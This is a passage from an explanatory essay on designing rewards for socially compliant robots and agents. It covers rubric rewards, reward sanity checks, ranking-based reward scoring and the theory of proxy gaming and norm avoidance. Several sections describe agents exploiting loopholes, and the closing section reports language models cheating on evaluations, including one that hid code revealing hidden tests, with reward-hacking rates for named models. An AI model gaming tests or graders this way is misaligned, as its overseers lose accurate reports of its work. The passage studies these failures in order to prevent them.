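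The rubric also gives revealing a medical condition the same reward as declining to help. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, identify this as a general weakness of adding up points, because different patterns of verdicts can produce the same total. Their method treats the items more like exam questions and gives more weight to those that best separate good answers from bad ones. With a small model, it scored an average of 1.7 points higher than GRPO across four sets of tasks in areas such as medicine and science. But it assumes that all the items reflect one underlying quality, which may not be true of a privacy rubric because privacy and helpfulness can conflict.

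A designer can instead make some items non-negotiable. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to use tools safely, breaking a strict item gives its whole group of items a penalty score. *PrivAct* (2026) applies a similar idea to privacy. An answer can earn a positive reward for helpfulness only if it leaks nothing. If it leaks anything, its helpfulness lowers its score, so the agent can't use private information to get a good score. The leak penalty depends on the fraction of private items leaked, raised to a power below 1, which makes the penalty for small leaks disproportionately large. With a power of 0.5, leaking one of two private items would incur 71% of the penalty for leaking both. Under such a reward, the answer with the home address would score below a refusal.

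*PrivAct* belongs to a line of work based on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that the context determines whether sharing information is right or wrong. A pharmacist may discuss the insulin with the customer, but the colleague doesn't need to know. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a model trained on about 700 artificial examples with a reward based on this theory. On PrivacyLens, a hand-annotated test, the model made substantially fewer inappropriate disclosures and remained about as useful.

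The reward may capture less of the context than the theory does. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) criticises *PrivAct* and a 2025 method called CI-RL for checking only whether listed words or attributes appear in the output. If the list contains "insulin", a reward that matches words would miss "please keep it in the fridge, she needs it for her diabetes". It would also penalise the assistant for saying "insulin" to the customer herself, unless the designer wrote a separate list for her.

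Rubrics are more flexible because the judge can interpret meaning, and a language model can also write the items. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models wrote 7 to 20 items for each question in medicine and science and labelled them essential, important, optional or pitfall. The models worked from reference answers, which substituted for costly human experts. Courtesy norms rarely come with reference answers, so their rubrics depend more on the writer's judgement. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) notes that such methods are only as good as their criteria, so it improves the criteria before training.

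*Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on 402 prompts, each with about seven criteria that experts had checked. Grading the whole run cost about $12. The model improved most on style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unsolved. For a courtesy norm, this suggests that the assistant will learn to write "I'm sorry for the wait" sooner than it learns when a wait is unreasonable.

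The judge makes mistakes too. *MetaRubric* examines judges that still credit an item after the researchers have removed the required evidence from the answer, and how such errors distort training. An agent can learn to exploit a lenient judge, so the designer should read a sample of the verdicts as well as the scores.

### Whose approval counts

All these methods turn the reactions of some group of people into numbers, and the choice of group can decide what the robot does. Suppose the designer asks people how many seconds of detour the robot should accept to avoid crossing the queue. People in the queue say 12 on average, and people waiting for parcels say 2. If the designer gives the two groups equal weight, the penalty for crossing is 7 seconds. The detour takes 8 seconds, so the robot crosses. If the designer counts only the people in the queue, the penalty is 12 seconds and the robot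 takes the detour.

Bicchieri's definition of a social norm helps somewhat here, because it ties a norm to a population whose members expect each other to follow it. For the queue, that population is the people who use the station. Someone waiting at home for a parcel wants it quickly, but the cost of travel time already covers that interest. If their impatience also lowers the queue penalty, the designer has counted it twice.

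These methods tend to favour some group's norms even when the designer hasn't chosen a group. A cost function learned from films of couriers reflects the couriers' habits, and one learned from complaints favours people who complain. With a rubric, the people who write the items have the most influence, followed by the language model that applies them. Eriksson and colleagues found that models that aren't told which society they are judging tend to answer much as they would for the United States. A company in another country could therefore write its principles locally and still have the model interpret words like "polite" or "private" by American standards.

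Passengers also disagree among themselves. Suppose 95 out of 100 put the penalty at 5, while the other 5, who are blind or unsteady on their feet, put it at 60. The average is 7.75, just below the 8 seconds the robot saves, so it crosses in front of everyone. More data from the same passengers would only make that average more precise. The designer could protect the five with a separate limit, such as never crossing directly in front of someone with a cane, and keep the average for everyone else.

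## Checking the cost before training on it

A designer can test the queue penalty before training a robot on it, whether they wrote the penalty themselves or estimated it from passengers. They describe a few trajectories, add up the reward for each, and check whether the totals rank the trajectories as people would. This takes only arithmetic, whereas training their largest driving agent took Jaeger and colleagues a week on a server with eight graphics processors.

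### Eight sanity checks

Suppose the delivery company's draft reward has three terms:

- −1 for every second, with a limit of 60 seconds per trip
- −20 for crossing a queue
- −30 for knocking someone over, which ends the trip

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a function like this. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw, while failing any of the last four is a warning to look more closely.

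| Check | What the designer asks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does a term reward a way of doing the task instead of its outcome? | A bonus for staying in the middle of the hall |
| 2. Wrong preferences | Do the returns contradict a clear human consensus about which of two trajectories is better? | Knocking someone over scores above standing still |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | How often can trips go wrong before standing still scores higher? | On nearly half of trips |
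| 4. Learnable loophole | Does a trained policy have a bad habit that raises its return? | Edging into a line until people step apart |
| 5. Missing attribute | Which outcomes that people care about have no term? | Blocking the paving for blind passengers |
| 6. Redundant attribute | Do two terms count the same outcome? | A crossing penalty and a personal-space cost |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Did someone tune the reward until one algorithm behaved well? | Raising a penalty after each bad test run |
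| 8. Incomplete description | Are the reward, discount, time step and end conditions all written down? | No record of whether a collision ends the trip |

For the first check, Knox and colleagues' advice is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". A bonus of 1 per second for staying in the middle of the hall cancels the cost of time, so a robot that stands there until the time limit gets 0. If going round the queue takes the robot out of the middle for 14 of the 18 seconds it needs for a delivery, that delivery gets −14.

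True attributes can conflict too. A fuel cost could discourage a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues reply that a correctly weighted fuel cost would hardly affect collisions, because avoiding a collision is worth far more than the fuel. Trading some of one true attribute for another can be worthwhile, but trading it for a shaping bonus makes the outcome worse. Designers can still use shaping if they keep it separate from the true reward and choose a form that leaves the best policy unchanged.

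The second check needs a few trajectories whose order is obvious to people:

| Trajectory | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Goes round the queue and delivers | −18 | −18 |
| Goes through the queue and delivers | −10 − 20 | −30 |
| Knocks someone over after 5 seconds | −5 − 30 | −35 |
| Stands still until the time limit | −60 | −60 |

Going round has a higher return than going through, as the designer intended. But knocking someone over also has a higher return than standing still, a ranking hardly anyone would agree with. The collision ends the trip early, which saves the robot 55 seconds of time costs, and the penalty is only 30. Any penalty above 55 corrects the order. Suppose the designer chooses 100, which lowers the collision's return to −105.

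The fourth check starts from observed behaviour. Suppose that, in a trial run, the robot edges into the queue until two people step apart, then drives through the gap and arrives after 13 seconds. The software counts a crossing only if the people on either side are close together, so it misses this one and the return is −13. Knox and colleagues suggest changing such a trajectory just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the returns. Here the changed trajectory goes round the queue and returns −18. The worse behaviour scores higher, so the reward probably has a loophole. If the designer also counts a crossing when people have to step aside, the return for edging through drops to −33.

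Redundant terms are easy to add by accident. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, both of which count damage to the car. If the delivery robot also has a personal-space cost, crossing a queue costs more than the 20 the station manager agreed to. The designer can decide which term should cover the discomfort of people in line and remove it from the other.

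### What the checks found in driving research

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, mostly with help from the papers' authors. Their survey dates from 2021, so it describes older reward functions.

Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, and two more arguably did. They rewarded behaviour such as overtaking, steering straight and staying in the centre of the lane. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian acting unpredictably. The researchers studied eight of the 13 closely, and none of these eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

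For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine reward functions, and seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.) These are three of the nine:

| Reward function | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives safely |
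|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward for CARLA, a popular driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving with a target speed | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crossing junctions with a blocked view | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA reward gave the car 1 for each metre of progress and deducted only 0.00002 for the worst possible collision damage. The city-driving reward penalised any difference from the target speed, so a parked car kept losing reward until time ran out. Only the junction reward ranked the three outcomes correctly.

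The last two checks also turned up warning signs. All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error, and only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount, time step and end conditions. The returns are estimates, because Knox and colleagues often had to assume a speed or route length, but they expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same overall pattern.

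### How much risk the reward allows

A reward function can put success, inaction and failure in the right order and still allow far too much risk. The third check looks for the indifference point, the chance of success $p$ at which setting out has the same expected return as staying put:

$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Solving for the share of trips that can end in a crash gives:

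$$1 - p = \frac{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{idle}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

Suppose success is worth 100 and staying put is worth 0. The return for a crash then determines how much risk the reward allows:

| Return for a crash | Crashes at the indifference point |
|---|---|
| −100 | 1 trip in 2 |
| −10,000 | 1 trip in 101 |
| About −100 million | 1 trip in a million |

With a reward of 100 and a crash penalty of 10,000, driving scores higher than staying parked unless more than one trip in 101 ends in a crash. The delivery robot's corrected draft is worse. It assigns −18 to a delivery, −60 to standing still and −105 to knocking someone over, so setting out scores higher than standing still even if the robot knocks someone over on 48% of trips. To lower that threshold to one trip in a million, the designer would need a penalty of about 42 million.

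A trained robot still scores higher if it avoids people, so it wouldn't necessarily knock them over on half its trips. The indifference point matters most when the robot can't find a safe way to do its job. A sensible driver might stay home in a blizzard, but a car with the first reward in the table would set out unless it expected to crash more than half the time.

To compare the nine driving rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted each indifference point into kilometres per collision. For a route of length $L$:

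$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) L$$

The fraction counts successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 accounts for the half-trip before the crash. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 manages. The strictest came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. Its indifference point was 1.02 km per collision, or about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometer as the researchers estimated for drunk teenagers. Their estimate is rough because it multiplies the crash rate of all drivers of that age by 37, but no plausible correction would eliminate so large a difference.

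The designer also needs some basis for choosing an acceptable risk. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million, based on what people pay to reduce small risks. If a trip is worth $10 more than staying at home, the two options are equally good when the risk is about one death in 1.16 million trips. The designer can therefore base the penalty for a death on a public figure, though it's hard to find an equivalent for offending people in a queue.

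A common worry is that such large penalties stop an agent from learning. A beginner crashes often, so it may correctly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use shaping carefully. For example, the collision penalty could start small and rise to its true value as the agent improves. The smaller penalty is then a temporary training aid, and the final reward still has the right risk tolerance. They add that no fixed lenient penalty solves the problem, because a penalty small enough to encourage a beginner to drive is too small for an expert. They didn't test this approach and list it as future work.

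### Driving rewards since the survey

Some later rewards still fail the same checks. Under the simple reward from Jaeger and colleagues, who cite the survey, a car that crashes halfway gets 49 (50 points for progress minus the collision penalty of 1), while one that stays parked gets 0. They kept the penalty small so that an agent early in training wouldn't score worse for driving than for staying parked. Even so, their trained agent hit far fewer pedestrians than one trained on the older Roach reward (0.01 against 0.45 on the benchmark's scale), although it also had 30 times as much training data. A good driver has a strong reason to avoid crashing because it loses the points for the rest of its route, but the low penalty matters more for a car that can't expect to finish safely.

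*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses no shaping. Its agents get 1 for reaching the goal and lose 0.75 for each collision or each time they leave the road. A car that crashes and stops gets −0.75, which is correctly below the 0 for staying parked. But runs continue after a collision, so a car that hits someone and drives on to its goal gets 0.25, which is more than it would get for staying parked.

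*SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator for many cars at once, gives a car 45 for reaching its goal and deducts 6 for a collision or 10 for a crash. It adds six shaping terms, including a penalty for driving slower than 1 m/s. Each metre of progress earns 2, so five metres offset the penalty for a crash. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) is stricter about collisions, with 200 for reaching the goal and −500 for a collision, though it also has shaping terms for lane position, heading and speed. If the goal and collision terms were the only ones and a parked car got 0, driving would still score higher than parking with collisions on up to 28% of trips.

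These examples don't show how common each fault is now, but reviews of the field describe similar problems. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises how driving rewards add objectives together and ignore the driving context, and calls for a framework for validating rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every step without a collision among the terms in use. A parked car would collect that bonus for the whole run.

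### Scoring a reward against people's rankings

Checking one pair of trajectories at a time shows that a reward is wrong, but not whether a new draft is better overall. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduce a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Someone who knows the task says which trajectory is better in each of a set of pairs, and the designer checks whether the returns agree. The score is a standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

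$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means that the reward reverses every preference.

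The delivery robot now has five trajectories, the four in the earlier table and the one in which it edges through the line. Passengers might disagree about three of the ten pairs these form, such as whether going through the queue is worse than never delivering, but the coefficient also works with a partial ranking. Suppose they agree on the other seven because they all think going round is best and knocking someone over is worst. The original draft gets two of the seven wrong, because it ranks edging through above going round and knocking someone over above standing still. There are no ties, so its score is (5 − 2)/7, or 0.43. Raising the collision penalty to 100 increases the score to 0.71, and then closing the loophole increases it to 1.

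Yet a robot that knocks someone over on up to 48% of trips has a higher expected return than one that stands still. The seven pairs miss this because none of them involves a gamble. Muslimani and colleagues also let people rank gambles, so the designer can add a pair comparing standing still with a policy that delivers on 90% of trips and knocks someone over on the other 10%. That policy's expected return is −26.7, well above the −60 for standing still. If passengers prefer a robot that stands still, the score falls to (7 − 1)/8, or 0.75.

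Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Neither does safe shaping, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same situation or the same mix of situations. But the coefficient gives every pair the same weight, so a reward that gets a collision wrong can score as well as one that gets a slight detour wrong.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The agent's task was to find food and water in a small grid world. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, which the researchers had generated from the task's own measure of success. Participants repeatedly chose between two reward functions, and a choice counted as correct if agents trained on that function performed better.

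| What participants saw | Correct choices | Workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 65% | 3.19 |
| The same, with each function's coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| The same, with a chart comparing the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the coefficient, just over half of the participants did no better than chance. The comparison leaves out the work of ranking the trajectories first. Twelve trajectories were a reasonable number in this small world, where scores based on 12 correlated at 0.83 with scores based on 1,200. The correlation rose to 0.93 with 25 trajectories, but a busy station probably needs more.

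Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a second study, in which another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Everyone saw the returns for each pair of trajectories, but only six people also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the target pad in 63% of runs, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five people's rewards. The difference was statistically significant, but with such small groups the size of the benefit is very uncertain. People who saw the coefficient also reported about 30% less workload, though they adjusted their weights almost as often, 44 times on average compared with 50.

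To avoid this manual work, the researchers turned the coefficient into a training objective called Soft-TAC. A count of correct pairs jumps when a pair changes order, so Soft-TAC replaces it with a smooth curve. Each pair contributes:

$$y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if people prefer the first trajectory and −1 if they prefer the second, and $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. The curve flattens when the difference in returns is large, so a few mislabelled pairs can't dominate the result. On the lander, the learned weights led to successful landings in 70% of runs, compared with 100% for the task's own reward.

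The researchers also used Soft-TAC to learn driving styles in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*. To learn a timid style, they compared recorded drives using signs of timidity such as few collisions and few overtaking attempts. Soft-TAC raised the collision penalty from the game agent's usual 0.5 to 2.4 and set the reward for overtaking to zero. Cars trained with this reward collided less, left the track less often and finished further back. Timid driving is closer to courtesy than landing on a pad is, but the designers had chosen which features the reward could use.

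### Designing for one place at a time

Changing the cost function to correct how it ranks two trajectories in one station can reverse the ranking in another. Suppose going round the queue takes an extra 8 seconds in the first station, 25 in the second and 40 in the third. The designer wants the robot to go round in the first two but cut through in the third, where the staff don't mind. A single penalty for cutting through has to be equivalent to between 25 and 40 seconds. That range is easy to find when the penalty is the only thing being adjusted, but much harder to find if the designer is also adjusting weights for clearance, speed and noise.

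*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* lets the designer handle each place separately. They might write a penalty of 10 for the first station, 30 for the second and 15 for the third, each of which works where it belongs. Averaging them gives 18, which would send the robot through the queue in the second station. Like inverse reward design, the method instead treats each penalty as evidence:

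$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_1, \dots, \tilde\theta_N) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i)$$

Here $\tilde\theta_i$ is the reward the designer wrote for place $M_i$, and $\theta$ is a candidate for the true reward. The first station suggests a penalty above 8, the second above 25, and the third below 40. Together they make a penalty between 25 and 40 most likely, although the designer never wrote down that range.

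In tests of the method, 30 crowd workers set rewards for a grid world and 60 set them for a robot arm. The arm had to move around a table while keeping its distance from a vase and from a person's head and torso. Participants adjusted sliders until the robot's path matched one shown on the screen. Across both tasks, working on one environment at a time took 51.4% less time than working on all of them together. In new environments, the resulting rewards led to 69.8% less regret, the true reward lost by not following the best possible path.

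In further grid-world experiments, the method had the clearest advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. Both methods were easy with two types, and with all five, participants had to balance everything at once with either method. The method saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. It led to lower regret overall.

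For the delivery robot, this suggests using a handful of halls that each pose a few of the relevant problems, such as one with a long queue and another with a narrow exit. The real task would still be harder than the experiment, because nobody will show the designer the correct path. The designer would have to agree with passengers and staff on what the robot should do in each hall before writing any numbers.

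### What paper checks miss

A designer can only compare trajectories that somebody has thought of, and nobody would have listed edging through the line before seeing a robot do it. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including very different kinds of behaviour, for instance from agents partly trained on different rewards, because a narrow selection can miss faults that only other behaviour would reveal. Using such agents requires some training, so the check can no longer be done purely on paper.

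Software can search more widely. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a reward as an automaton with separate running totals for safety, comfort and progress. A verification program tests the automaton together with a model of the vehicle. One rule is that no reward may increase after an unsafe situation, so that the car can't make up for a safety penalty by driving comfortably or getting further. The result holds for the model, which may leave out how people react when a robot edges towards them.

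The people who provide the rankings can also be wrong. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient may mislead designers if stated preferences don't reflect what people really believe. For example, someone may not mind a robot slipping through a queue when they watch it on video, but may object when they are standing in the queue themselves.

Finally, a sound reward can still train a bad policy. Knox and colleagues calculated returns without discounting, but most of the systems they studied discounted rewards during training. With ten steps per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 10,000 a minute away is discounted to about 24 at the start. The learning algorithm matters too. Comparing returns before training would not have predicted how much mini-batch size affected the results of Jaeger and colleagues.

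## How agents game the cost of a norm

A delivery robot that edges into a queue until two people step apart can score better than one that goes around the queue. This is *proxy gaming*: scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the true objective. Researchers also call it reward hacking or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. Some of the systems made real discoveries, and others did what the task literally specified but missed its purpose. Both results came from the same kind of search for a high score, so a designer can't switch off the search without losing the discoveries too.

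### When gaming is possible

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}$ and $J_{\text{true}}$ be a policy's expected return under the proxy and under the true objective. The two functions are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

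An agent can game a proxy if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy score but makes the real outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, a higher proxy score never means a worse outcome.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth 2 to the owner. Roughly, a designer can leave things out as long as together they matter no more than any single thing included. Leaving out small courtesies can easily fail this test, because there are so many of them.

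The test becomes much harder to pass if the agent can also choose at random between behaviours. Suppose the designer's proxy puts three behaviours in the right order but gets one of the values wrong:

| Behaviour | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Goes round the queue | 10 | 10 |
| Squeezes past the last person | 9 | 5 |
| Cuts through | 0 | 0 |

A robot that goes round on 60% of trips and cuts through on the other 40% averages 6 on both the proxy reward and the true reward. The proxy reward is higher for this policy than for always squeezing past (6 against 5), although the true reward is much lower (6 against 9). Skalse and colleagues prove that such a reversal exists whenever the agent can choose any randomised policy, unless one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically. If the agent has only a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist.

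By this standard almost every proxy is hackable, which makes the definition a poor guide to which proxies are dangerous. It says that a harmful change is possible, and training may never find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition that starts from a reference policy, such as the way people already behave. The proxy must correlate with the true objective under that policy. An agent games the proxy if optimising it leads to a worse true outcome than the reference policy achieves:

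$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{optimised}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this is less strict than the earlier definition. For the delivery robot, the reference policy could be the human couriers. There is no queue on most of their trips, so a shorter trip is usually a better one. Suppose that when a queue does block the way, crossing it does harm worth 12 seconds, so that going through has a true cost of 22 and going round 18. If 90% of couriers go round, their average cost on these trips is 18.4. A robot trained on travel time alone always goes through, at a cost of 22, so it does worse than the couriers and is gaming the proxy. But if all the couriers pushed through queues, a robot that did the same would not count as gaming the proxy.

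### Why it gets worse with more optimisation

A proxy can work well at first and fail later, even if the proxy doesn't change. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains this with a simple model. A person values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot's proxy includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy's value.

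Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. The process can't settle earlier, because while any missing attribute is above its minimum, the robot can score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

Take four goods of equal worth, say speed, safety, quiet and courtesy. None can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designer's proxy includes only speed and safety. As the robot optimises, the numbers change like this:

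| Speed and safety, each | Quiet and courtesy, each | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy and the total value rise together up to the second row, so a designer who tested the robot at that point would be pleased with it. Optimising past 5 each lowers the total from 20 to about 14.1. The last step is the most wasteful, since it adds 0.14 to the proxy and lowers the total by 1.9.

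In this example the loss stops at 14.1 because quiet and courtesy can't go below 0. The second theorem covers cases where a missing attribute can fall much further. Pick any level of total value, however low. Optimising the proxy will eventually push the total below it, provided that the missing attribute's minimum is low enough. This holds if there is no way to push an attribute up or down without limit while keeping the total above a fixed level. The condition excludes some simple worlds. If the four goods shared a budget of 20 and traded one for one, the robot could drive courtesy down forever and the total would stay at 20. The theorem therefore applies where each extra unit of speed costs more and more of something else, which seems a fair description of hurrying through a crowd. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a designer who keeps updating the proxy can do better.)

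The model has the robot improve its score gradually, but real training can produce sudden changes. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, published one of the first systematic experiments. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks, including traffic control and a pandemic response. The proxies had three kinds of flaw, which the delivery robot's cost could share:

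- **Wrong weights.** The designer sets the queue penalty at 5 when the harm is worth 12.
- **Wrong measure.** The designer counts complaints instead of disturbance.
- **Wrong scope.** The cameras cover the hall but not the corridor, so the robot disturbs people in the corridor.

They then trained agents with neural networks of very different sizes. Under five of the nine proxies, optimisation lowered the true reward, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly once the network was large enough. In one task the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged, slowing the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Stopping raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway kept their speed, but the people in the stopped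 car made no progress.

Larger networks sometimes did better on both the proxy and the true score, as in an aeroplane game. But elsewhere, agents gamed the proxy even when the two scores remained strongly correlated. A company that tests its robot with a small network and finds it courteous therefore can't assume it will stay courteous with a larger one.

### Norm avoidance

Even a well-chosen penalty fails if the agent can make the norm stop applying. *Norm avoidance* means obeying the letter of a norm while defeating its purpose, for example by bringing about an exception to it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a driverless tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. The tram earns more if it carries more passengers, so it waits at the stop until it is late, picks up extra people, and then speeds to make up the time.

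Another example is a version of Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts, except in self-defence when an orange ghost is next to the player. Eating ghosts still earns points, so an agent that maximises reward has a reason to seek out orange ghosts. People also seek out exceptions. Alcaraz notes that dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

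A penalty for violations doesn't deter this behavior. In Alcaraz's terms, an exception *defeats* a norm, and an agent violates a norm only if it breaks one that is still in force. The late tram that speeds doesn't comply with the limit, but its penalty is zero because it hasn't violated a norm. Alcaraz distinguishes this from ordinary proxy gaming because the agent does accomplish its task, but in a way the designer would reject.

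The designer can't just penalise every use of an exception, because a tram that is late through no fault of its own is supposed to speed up. The penalty has to depend on who caused the exception. Alcaraz has the agent learn a value $Q_D(s, a, n)$ for each state $s$, action $a$ and norm $n$. It is 0 if the norm will stay in force after the action and −1 if an exception will defeat it. The agent is responsible for the defeat if it chose $a$ when some other available action $x$ was better in this respect:

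$$Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n)$$

For the tram, leaving on time has a value of 0 and waiting has a value of −1, so a tram that waits is responsible for being late. If a fallen tree blocks the track, both actions have a value of −1, so the tram isn't responsible. The software stores the result for the rest of the trip, much as the automaton for the wave rule records a wave.

This definition is strict when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the delivery robot may cross a queue if a passenger waves it through. The chance of a wave is 5% if the robot heads straight round the queue, 40% if it stops and waits politely, and 90% if it parks against someone's suitcase and beeps. The values of these options are about −0.05, −0.4 and −0.9. Under this definition, the robot is responsible for the wave if it beeps, as it should be, but also if it waits politely. To permit polite asking, the designer would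 have to add a tolerance or write a narrower exception.

Responsibility alone doesn't settle whether the agent has avoided a norm. Alcaraz allows two excuses for failing to comply with a defeated norm:

1. Something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and no compliant route to the goal exists.
2. The agent defeated the norm while properly pursuing another goal that it could not have reached otherwise.

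(The formal wording requires both excuses at once, but Alcaraz's explanation and test cases treat either one as enough.)

Alcaraz compared a policy that only maximises reward with three that rank their aims strictly:

- **Lex** first minimises violations, then failures to comply with norms that the agent itself defeated, and only then maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two aims just before reward, which are to reach as many goals as possible and then to avoid any failure to comply.
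- **Lex-O** works like Lex-C but accepts the second excuse.

The six test cases below cover the possible combinations of who defeated the norm, whether a compliant route exists and whether the agent has another goal. The last four columns show which policies made the right choice:

| Case | Right choice | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked; it is, and there is no other route | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
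| The same, but a longer route is open | Take the longer route | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Energy system may buy extra power only if it has used too little from a shared pool | Use the proper amount and don't buy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but it uses less because it gives energy to neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tram can wait for passengers and then speed | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
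| The same at a busy stop, where serving more people is a goal | Wait, then keep to the limit and shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reward-maximising policy handled one case correctly, and the ranked policies handled four, five and six correctly. The fourth case is debatable, because one could argue that a system that gains from its own generosity should not use the exception. Alcaraz accepts this and suggests Lex-C for anyone who takes that view.

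Each of these worlds has only a handful of states, and every action has one certain result. Alcaraz built the cases from the same features that the methods were designed to handle, so a score of six out of six shows that the ranking does what its author intended but is weak evidence of how it would work in a station hall. Lex-C and Lex-O need someone to label the goals in advance. None of the methods covers agents that help each other. If one delivery robot blocks the way round so that another may cut through the queue, the second robot isn't responsible for the exception it uses.

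### How often language models game their tests

For language-model agents, the proxy is often a set of automatic tests or a grader. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Because of the cheating, METR didn't consider any of the three estimates reliable.

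Other studies give very different rates. Most of these figures come from *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools. The figures for impossible tasks, which an agent can pass only by gaming them, come from *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model.

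| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Gamed 0% of tasks |
| The same | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Gamed 13.9% of tasks |
| Impossible coding tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | Gamed 37.5% |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gamed 45.0% |
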